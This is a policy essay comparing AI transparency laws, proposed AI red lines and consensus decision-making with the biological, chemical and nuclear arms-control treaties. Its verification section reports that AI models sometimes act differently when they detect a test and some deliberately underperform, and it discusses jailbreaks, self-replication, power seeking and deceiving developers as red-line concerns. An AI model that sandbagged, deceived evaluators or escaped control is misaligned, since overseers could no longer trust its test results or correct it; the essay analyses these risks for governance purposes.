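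Companies also publish system cards for the models they release. These can run to hundreds of pages and often contain far more evidence than a framework or questionnaire, but companies have sometimes published them late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. The Google and OpenAI cases depended on what counted as a release or a frontier model, much as governments differ over what counts as biodefence.

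Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The criteria and some of the companies changed, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM was not competing at the frontier.

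The main voluntary AI reports are public, and researchers and journalists read them, so privacy and neglect are smaller problems for AI than for the BWC. A single team can study 12 AI frameworks closely, but nobody has the job of reading 113 government reports in six languages. The larger weakness of AI reporting is that it is incomplete. Outside readers can notice when a company omits a test, but they generally can't tell whether it ran a test properly or left out an embarrassing result.

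Competition can encourage or discourage disclosure. A business customer may prefer a developer that documents its models, and a company that publishes nothing gets bad press. But a detailed report can help rivals or delay a launch. The model cards published after their models were released suggest that developers often put launching ahead of disclosure.

### From promises to legal duties

BWC members have argued for decades over whether they must report. EU and California lawmakers have already settled much of that question for AI companies, because companies, unlike states, are subject to governments that can require them to report.

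Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

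California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also release a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

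The two laws correct different failures:

| Failure | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting | Fines | Penalties |
| Reporting incompletely | The AI Office can demand more information and test models | Penalties for false statements, but companies write their own frameworks |
| Reporting privately | Full model reports go to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary | Frameworks and model reports are public, with redactions |
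| Nobody analysing reports | The AI Office has the job and the powers | No body has to judge whether a framework is good enough |

The EU's arrangement comes closer to providing a reader with the authority to ask questions, which CBMs lack. But if the AI Office has too few experts, long reports may go unread, and outsiders won't be able to read them instead because they are confidential. California lets outsiders read more, but a company can comply with the law by writing a vague framework and following it.

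Definitions will also leave gaps in reporting. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not meet that test. It might meet a separate test for models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but only if the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Companies will make the first judgement about such cases, as governments do when they decide whether an outbreak is unusual enough to report on Form B.

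For large companies that do business in Europe or California, the BWC's experience is therefore more a warning about inaccurate reports than about missing ones, since a legal duty to report does not give anyone an independent view of what happened inside the company. In the support unit's poll, 77 per cent of the officials who answered saw value in discussing the reports together, which BWC members still do not do. AI regulators could hold such discussions from the start at little expense, before companies get used to filing reports that nobody questions.

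Neither law solves the problem of voluntary reporting between governments. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California cannot compel the Chinese government to disclose anything. If the United States and China agreed to exchange yearly reports on their own frontier projects, they would be in much the same position as BWC members, because each could leave out its most sensitive work and no court could order it to correct the report.

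## AI red lines compared with treaty prohibitions

Unlike reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), AI companies' reports are not tied to an agreed international ban. Scientists and campaigners have tried to establish such a ban by proposing red lines.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024 a group of prominent Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series of conferences. They recalled the international coordination that had helped to avert nuclear war, and proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

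| Red line | No AI system should... | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system at least about as able, without explicit human approval and help | Capability |
| Power seeking | act to increase its power and influence unduly | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the BWC or CWC | Effect on what people can do |
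| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Capability |
| Deception | be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Capability |

The other four red lines depend on the one against deception, since a regulator can't enforce a ban on self-replication if the system hides that it can replicate. The scientists called the list incomplete and planned to add to it at later meetings. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, using tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

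The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, both non-profits, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

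The campaign gave examples of possible red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that nobody can shut down, but left the choice and the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, because people worried about children's safety and people worried about nuclear war could sign the same text. It also postponed the hardest part of the work, which was agreeing on the lines. When 76 experts met in London that December to discuss what the lines might be, their suggestions ranged from nerve agents to criminal sentencing and the centralised collection of personal data. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises the meeting, says the participants did not fully agree on the list.

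### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call wanted. They had made several weaker ones.

In September, leaders or ministers of about twenty countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said AI must remain under human control and called for mandatory testing before release. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Crossing such a threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas crossing a red line is supposed to be forbidden. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list of signatories when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the call in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

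France, Britain and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. The signatories also promised to work on common evaluation methods and share information about serious incidents, but the declaration bans nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

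The nearest thing to a new red line came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent applying the new rule first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

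On 24 November António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would take the work to late 2027, well past the campaign's deadline.

Six days later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes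 and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These are mostly goals and procedures, and a government could agree to all four without knowing which specific act it had promised to prevent.

Some jurisdictions have gone further in their own laws. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation. These bans cover how people use AI, while most of the Beijing red lines concern what a system can do.

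### Thiodiglycol and the general purpose criterion

The two treaties ban acts by governments. In Article I of the BWC, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same promise covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Article III forbids members to transfer any of these items to anyone or to help others make or acquire them. Article I of the CWC, excerpted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, opens with almost the same wording as the BWC's, "never under any circumstances". It also bans transferring chemical weapons and helping anyone with a forbidden activity. Unlike the BWC, it explicitly forbids members to use the weapons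 or make military preparations to use them.

Negotiators could not ban every dangerous chemical because some have civilian uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, as a solvent in inks, but it is also a precursor, or ingredient, of sulfur mustard, better known as mustard gas. In the 1980s Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of it from Western suppliers and used it to make mustard gas for its war against Iran. A total ban would have hurt ink makers, but without any rule a government could have stockpiled the chemical for weapons and stopped just short of making them.

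The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) deals with dual-use chemicals through its general purpose criterion. Under Article II, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack or law enforcement. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. A drum of thiodiglycol that an ink factory can lawfully keep as a solvent is therefore a chemical weapon if an army keeps it to make mustard gas, even before any gas is made. The quantity rule makes it harder to lie about the purpose, since a factory that uses 5 tonnes a year would struggle to explain a stock of 200 tonnes.

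This settles what is legal but gives inspectors little guidance on where to look. The treaty therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and which plants the OPCW routinely inspects. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas to illustrate them. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Thiodiglycol, a precursor, is in Schedule 2. A country must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne of it a year, and inspectors can visit if the amount exceeds 10 tonnes. Thionyl chloride, another precursor, is in Schedule 3 because it has large industrial uses. Plants must be declared if they produce more than 30 tonnes of it and can be inspected above 200 tonnes.

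The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one missing from the treaty's lists, called schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because industry needs enormous amounts of it, but dropping it on people is still a chemical attack, as investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found in Syria. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted in 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, but the convention already banned them as weapons. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, which brought them under the treaty's inspection rules. It was the first change to the lists, and it took effect the following June.

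The Beijing statement is structured somewhat like the CWC. Regulators would use its registration thresholds to decide where to look, as they do with the CWC's schedules, while the red lines would apply to every system, registered or not. However, the statement has no equivalent of the CWC's purpose test. Security companies need software that can break into computers so that they can find weaknesses before criminals do. Read literally, the cyberattack red line would ban an AI system with this ability even if only defenders used it. A rule modelled on the CWC could allow the capability for defensive work, provided the circumstances fitted that purpose. Regulators might check, for example, whether the developer admitted only vetted users and recorded what they did.

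A rule based on purpose would work less well for a chatbot with millions of users. An ink maker and an army producing mustard gas have separate drums of thiodiglycol, but a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can use the same copy of a model at the same time. A regulator might therefore learn very little about the danger from the developer's purpose, even if that purpose is entirely peaceful.

### Clause by clause

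The treaties, the Beijing statement and Burnham's proposal differ on almost every practical question:

| Question | BWC | CWC | Beijing statement | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Member states | Member states | Nobody yet; it wants duties for developers and governments | G20 governments, if they agree |
| What does it ban? | Making, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons, and helping others to make or acquire them | The same for chemical weapons, plus use, military preparations for use, and help with any banned activity | Five capabilities, behaviours or effects | No specific act |
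| What does it exempt? | Agents whose type and quantity fit a peaceful or protective purpose | Chemicals whose type and quantity fit a permitted purpose | Replication or improvement with human approval and help | Not yet specified |
| How can it change? | Members agree on interpretations at review conferences | Members can interpret the ban and amend the schedules | Scientists add lines at later meetings | Not yet specified |
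| Who checks? | No inspectorate | OPCW | Developers prove compliance to regulators, whose rules face an international audit | Independent experts |

The first row contains a drafting problem. Nearly every sentence of the Beijing list begins with "No AI system should", but an AI system cannot sign a treaty or be punished for breaking one. Nor can it violate the BWC or CWC, which bind only their member states. Those states must pass laws that bind the people and companies under their control. The Global Call does not specify the red lines for AI, but it proposes enforcing them in the same way. A treaty would set common rules, and national regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and penalise violations. An international body similar to the IAEA could verify compliance.

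Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and AI already does part of the work of building its successors. The Beijing statement exempts self-improvement that humans explicitly approve and assist, but it doesn't say how much they must do. A manager who approved a month of automated research with one signature might satisfy it. The CWC addresses a similar problem by requiring the quantity of a chemical to match its stated purpose, so the owner's word alone isn't enough. An AI rule would need comparable evidence, perhaps of how many changes a person had reviewed.

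### One red line in three versions

The red line against assisting with weapons of mass destruction has the strongest basis in existing law. Several participants at the London meeting wanted to tie it to the BWC, the CWC and the NPT, and to ask courts to apply those treaties to AI, because they feared that negotiating a new treaty could produce something weaker. The CWC forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" with banned activities, so a government that knowingly supplied a chemical weapons programme with an AI system would violate the treaty. It is much less clear that a government violates it when a private company releases a model and someone else later misuses it.

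The slogan also covers at least three rules. One would limit what a model is capable of, another how it behaves when someone asks for help, and another what people may use it for:

| Question | Limit on capability | Limit on behaviour | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | No model may be able to give substantial help with such a weapon | Models must refuse to give that help | Nobody may use AI to develop such a weapon |
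| Whom would it bind? | Developers | Developers and companies that run models | Everyone, through criminal law |
| What might it exempt? | Restricted models for medicine and biodefence | Help for authorised researchers | Work that the weapons treaties allow |
| How would it change? | Regulators revise the tests as science advances | Testers add each new way of getting round a refusal | It covers new methods automatically |
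| Who could check? | Experts with full access to the model | Outside testers, before and after release | Police and intelligence agencies |

The limit on use most closely resembles the treaty prohibitions. Like the general purpose criterion, it would apply to weapons nobody has yet invented. But it would add little for chemical and biological weapons, because making one is already illegal, whether or not the maker learned how from an AI.

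A limit on behaviour is meant to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a system that must refuse to help with biological weapons however hard a user tries to make it comply. The essay confines the rule to "unauthorised" users, so someone would have to decide who counts as authorised. Once a developer publishes a model, users can also modify their own copies to remove the refusals, a risk that the companies behind the Paris Declaration acknowledged.

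Only a limit on capability would remain fairly effective after a model is published, since users could not get from the model knowledge it lacked. It would also have the biggest drawback. Much of the knowledge that helps people make a pathogen more dangerous also helps others make vaccines, so a model without it would be less useful for both.

None of these versions fits nuclear weapons well. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for now, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The Beijing red line makes no exception for any of these countries. Taken literally, it would stop American and Chinese weapons laboratories from using AI in ways that substantially improve their ability to design warheads. The scientists may well have wanted this restriction, but neither government has offered to accept it.

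### Vague treaties and vague red lines

Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are less precise than a schedule of chemicals, but the treaties also have vague passages, which members often took decades to clarify. Article I of the BWC doesn't explicitly mention using biological weapons, and members didn't declare that it effectively bans their use until a review conference in 1996. They have also confirmed that it covers artificially created or altered organisms, so genetically engineered ones are not exempt.

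The CWC lets police use some toxic chemicals, but it was vague about law enforcement, and countries disagreed about how far this permission went. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. In 2021 the treaty's members decided, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not justify using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The treaty also bans riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" without defining the phrase.

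An AI agreement would not need perfect definitions at the start. Arms-control treaties could work despite some vagueness because their central cases were clear. Nobody seriously argued that a shell full of mustard gas was an industrial product, and members could argue about harder cases at regular meetings. A red line against self-replication might work similarly. A system that copies itself to an outside server without permission has clearly crossed it, and regulators could deal with disputes over backups later.

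Power seeking has a much less obvious central case. The OECD essay raises the question of whether a system is seeking power when it gives a persuasive answer or acquires more compute for a harmless task a user has set. It suggests defining power seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is more precise but perhaps too broad, since a system that installed a useful program at its user's request might qualify. The essay's other suggestion, a list of special cases, looks more promising and is closer to how the treaties developed.

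AI rules might also have less time to develop. The chemistry of mustard gas did not change in the 33 years between the CWC's signing in 1993 and 2026. Participants at the London meeting thought any threshold for AI self-improvement would look arbitrary because the process is continuous and has already begun.

### Lines that nobody can test reliably

Even clearly defined AI red lines would be hard to verify. A chemist can identify mustard gas in a sample without relying on its owner's account, but testers have no equally reliable way to establish that an AI model will never help with a weapon or deceive its developers.

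If testers ask a model for forbidden help 10,000 times and it refuses every time, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, up to 300 of a million similar requests from users could still succeed. This estimate assumes that users ask in the same ways as the testers. In practice, people search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and share the ones that work.

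Testing whether a model "substantially" increases someone's abilities is harder still. Researchers can run an uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who don't. They cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. Suppose 5 out of 100 people succeed at such a task without AI and 10 out of 100 with it. The success rate has doubled, but in a trial this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to detect it reliably. Regulators would then have to decide whether the increase counts as substantial.

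The red line on deception is hard to verify because AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and some have deliberately performed below their ability. An honest model and a very good deceiver could therefore produce the same clean result. Chemical inspectors did not face this problem, since mustard gas does not change when someone takes a sample. In a letter quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham on 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the institute is right, developers cannot yet prove that they meet even the first guardrail of the Manchester Compact, which is that AI should do what people want.

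The OECD essay accepts that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line, but says they should have to prove it anyway. It compares them with the operators of nuclear power stations, who must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before they switch on a reactor. Regulators do not relax that standard when engineers do not yet know how to meet it. The safety argument is sound, but the requirement would turn a list of narrow prohibitions into something close to a halt on frontier AI, at least until testing improved. Supporters of red lines present them as the minimum on which rival governments could agree, but if developers had to prove compliance first, those governments would be agreeing to much more.

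## Consensus rules and the power to block

Rival governments would also need a way to make joint decisions when writing, updating or enforcing an AI agreement. Most arms-control forums use consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects and adopts the decision if nobody does. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass, or object and stop it. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), often describes consensus as a solution nobody likes but everyone can live with.

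### Yellow text and green text

BWC members set up Meyer's Working Group at their 2022 review conference, putting verification back on the agenda for the first time since the protocol talks collapsed in 2001. The group's mandate requires consensus, and the group has to cover seven topics and design two new bodies, one to advise members on scientific developments and one to organise international cooperation and assistance.

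CBW Events explains that Meyer circulates a draft report in which colours show how far negotiation of the text has progressed. Green text has been agreed in a formal session, where every delegation can take part. Yellow text has been through informal consultations only. Text without a colour is still open, and square brackets mark wording that some delegations have proposed and others have not accepted. Even green text is provisional. Delegations agree to it on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document, and if they don't, no delegation is bound by its earlier concessions.

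About half of the draft was green in December 2025 and about 70 per cent in February 2026. By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent was green or yellow. That figure makes agreement look closer than it was, because the remaining 6.5 per cent contained the hardest disputes, and any of them could prevent agreement on the rest.

The August session also showed that informal agreements may not hold. At earlier sessions, turning yellow text green had been fairly routine. This time a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others then held up more of them. Meyer asked several delegations why they had accepted wording in informal talks that they now refused in public. A small-group meeting that afternoon achieved little, and he sent everyone home to think about whether they wanted to be serious. Over the next few days he divided the disputes among smaller groups, each with its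 own facilitator. This worked better, although some delegations had only one person available and could not follow all the groups.

When the session ended, members still disagreed about export restrictions and about whether future verification arrangements might be legally binding. The United States still objected to letting anyone other than member states pay into an assistance fund. Limiting contributions to member states would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands said it would then be unlikely to contribute by itself.

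CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes an argument over whether review conferences should choose the scientific body's broad themes "by consensus". Some delegations wanted to keep the phrase, while others wanted to delete it because the Working Group would otherwise be telling a review conference how to make decisions. Meyer set the question aside in August so that other work could continue. If the phrase stays, one government could block the choice of themes for the new scientific body to study.

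The group's tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres urged the members to agree on the report that week, so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it. The conference after that is not due until 2032. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work to another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged attacks.

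### How Russia emptied the annual meetings

The Working Group had come close to creating the two bodies two years earlier. In December 2024, Meyer wanted members to approve them so the bodies could start work in 2025. On the second-to-last evening, Russia argued that the group's mandate required it to finish every other topic first. Bencini, whose conference had written the mandate, disagreed. None of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its reading, but the deal still failed.

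By custom, delegates in a formal session do not name the country that objected in informal talks, so Belgium's delegate had to ask the next day which country had objected. Meyer told the meeting that he owed them an apology, saying, "I thought the devil was confined to the details." CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) calls his speech the most furious its author had seen in international diplomacy. The session closed without adopting even a record of its proceedings.

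A government can have a good reason to refuse to approve part of a package early. Iran also wanted members to adopt everything at once, and a government that cares most about the unfinished topics loses leverage if the others get what they want first. Russia's objections at the BWC's annual meetings are harder to defend, because they were about who could attend and speak, and they prevented debate on everything else.

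Russia complained that observers such as NATO and the European Union were criticising member states at BWC meetings. It would not agree on how observers could take part, so members could not adopt rules of procedure. Without those rules they could not hold a substantive meeting, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explains. In 2023 they heard an oral report from the Working Group without discussing it and set the dates for the following year.

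In 2024 none of the three regional groups would nominate a chair, apparently in part because they expected the same argument. A Bulgarian ambassador finally took the job solely to get a report adopted. CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024) calculates that members used about 25 minutes of the 18 hours they had booked the room and interpreters for.

In 2025 the chair suspended the meeting for 20 minutes to look for a compromise. After 90 minutes, she announced that the meeting would be purely procedural, and it closed the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). For three years running, members had no proper debate on how to manage the treaty's work and budget.

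The BWC's rules of procedure allow voting, but its members have never voted. Most governments hesitate to start voting because they might be in the minority next time. Russia's power over the annual meetings therefore depended partly on other members choosing not to call a vote. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that different countries have blocked agreement on the BWC at different times. The United States blocked agreement in 2001 and might not welcome a precedent for outvoting a major power.

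### The Conference on Disarmament

The consensus rule has stopped work for much longer at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member forum in Geneva where governments negotiate worldwide treaties. Its members completed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992 and most of the work on a nuclear test ban by 1996, but have not produced a treaty since.

Each year, members of the Conference on Disarmament must agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, so a dispute over one subject can hold up all the others. For years China and Russia wanted talks on weapons in space, while the United States wanted talks only on ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme that covered both subjects, but Pakistan prevented them from carrying it out.

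Pakistan feared that a production ban would lock in an Indian advantage in existing stocks, a serious security concern that would exist under any voting rule. But the consensus rule allowed Pakistan's objection to one treaty to stop work on other subjects too, so members that wanted to negotiate about space could not proceed.

### How AI disappeared from the nuclear treaty's draft

An objection can also change a text long before anyone formally blocks it. At the 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, produced five drafts in four weeks and removed a great deal of disputed wording.

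An early draft called for humans to keep full and effective control of nuclear weapons at all times, and for governments to reduce the risks from AI. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go* that the next draft, circulated on 21 May, only listed emerging technologies as a subject for discussion. The last draft did not mention AI. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone had opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command and control.

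Russia got the AI wording removed from the draft, but the document still failed because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

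A conference president can sometimes put pressure on an objector. If Viet had formally proposed the draft, the United States or Iran would have had to block it openly. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes this as one of the strongest forms of pressure a president can apply. Viet wanted to remain neutral, so he did not propose the draft and announced that there was no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that he then asked for agreement on procedural steps to strengthen future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

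Objectors do not always win, even under consensus rules. The United States tried to remove the draft's support for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but the large majority that favoured the treaty kept that language in. However, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to weaken the passages on disarmament. Elbahtimy found that by the final day, many of the NPT's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed.

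### Going round a veto

When India blocked the finished test-ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, Australia took an identical text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

This rescued the text but did not secure India's consent. The treaty comes into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including India, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The effort was still worthwhile, because the treaty's monitoring network is operating and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since the vote.

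Campaigners against landmines left a forum that required consensus to seek a ban elsewhere. In May 1996, a UN conference on conventional weapons agreed to restrict the mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately and sign it by the end of 1997. By that deadline, 122 countries had signed in Ottawa. The negotiators could have decided disputed points by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not impose the exceptions it wanted, including one for Korea.

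But the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of the landmine treaty. It did a lot to make landmines unacceptable elsewhere, but its members remained exposed to neighbours that had not joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. Rauf puts its membership at 99, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has sent an observer to the members' meetings.

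Under the CWC, members can vote on matters of substance if they fail to reach consensus. The chair first postpones the decision for 24 hours and keeps looking for a compromise. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia called this illegitimate and has rejected the resulting findings, but it has not left the CWC. Even with voting available, the 2018 and 2023 review conferences both ended without an agreed final document.

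The CWC also lets a single state block a change to the treaty's main obligations by voting against it at an amendment conference. Technical changes, such as adding a chemical to the inspection lists, can pass by a two-thirds vote if a state objects. An AI treaty could likewise let any state veto new prohibitions but not changes to compute thresholds and tests, which would need updating much more often.

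### Why governments keep consensus

A majority can adopt a treaty but cannot make any country join it. This is the best argument for consensus, especially when a few countries hold most of the weapons or technology. Guthrie believes that the BWC protocol negotiators could have continued after the American rejection in 2001 if they had not needed consensus. He is right about the procedure, but winning a vote would not have brought in the American biotechnology industry, and many diplomats saw little point in a protocol without it.

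Consensus can also work between hostile powers. Chatham House gives the example of the NPT's 1985 review conference, held when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to produce an agreed document because both valued the treaty. The same rule failed in 2026, which suggests that consensus depends heavily on whether the main powers want the result.

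The possibility of a vote can make consensus easier to reach, because a government that can be outvoted has more reason to compromise than one with a guaranteed veto. In 1995 NPT members had to decide how long the treaty would last, and its terms allowed a majority to choose. Canada collected more than 100 co-sponsors for extending it indefinitely. Once it was clear that this proposal would win, its opponents had a reason to bargain for related promises on disarmament and the Middle East, and the conference extended the treaty without a vote.

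### Decision rules in AI proposals

Some of the best-known AI proposals barely address how governments would make decisions. OpenAI's founders did not explain how governments would direct the authority they imagined. The Beijing statement on red lines includes no procedure for governments to adopt or change them. Shaw and colleagues, describing an April 2026 conference at Asilomar, California, warn that consensus diplomacy can discourage bold and timely action on new technology, but none of the conference's seven principles sets out a better way for governments to decide.

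Other AI texts do address the question. Wasil and colleagues looked at how the governing bodies of existing agreements balance power between countries. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests that governments could start with a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states, neither of which would give one country a veto at the outset.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law requires its members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, and an amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it. These requirements could work for broad principles about rights, but they would be a poor way to update a list of dangerous capabilities.

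A deal between the United States and China would need both governments' consent whatever the rule, so what matters is who makes decisions afterwards. New START's joint commission could leave a complaint unresolved if the two sides disagreed. The jointly governed secretariat in Daley's plan for declaring large training runs could deadlock in the same way if both governments had to approve each inspection.

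Whether an inspection goes ahead by default can matter as much as the number of votes required. An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs the Executive Council's approval, whereas a challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The United States and China could copy the CWC by letting the secretariat's request stand unless both governments agreed to withdraw it. The inspected country could still refuse entry, but it would be openly breaking the agreement instead of using a veto under it.

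A club of willing states could move faster because its founders would choose the members and rules. The signatories of September's call for control of frontier AI and November's Paris Declaration are early examples, but they do not include the United States or China, which, like the countries missing from the landmine ban, have the most to give up.

An AI club might have more influence over countries that don't join than the landmine campaigners did. If Taiwan and the Netherlands joined, the club could use their dominance in advanced chipmaking to restrict new chips to countries that follow its rules. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would risk a serious dispute with Washington or Beijing, and a country that already had a large stock of chips could hold out for some time.

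Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would go through the G20, which has no voting rules and works by consensus. In November 2025, though, leaders at the Johannesburg summit adopted a declaration over the objections of the United States, which had boycotted the meeting. Burnham might be able to get an AI text adopted the same way, but it would lack the support of the government with authority over most of the leading developers.

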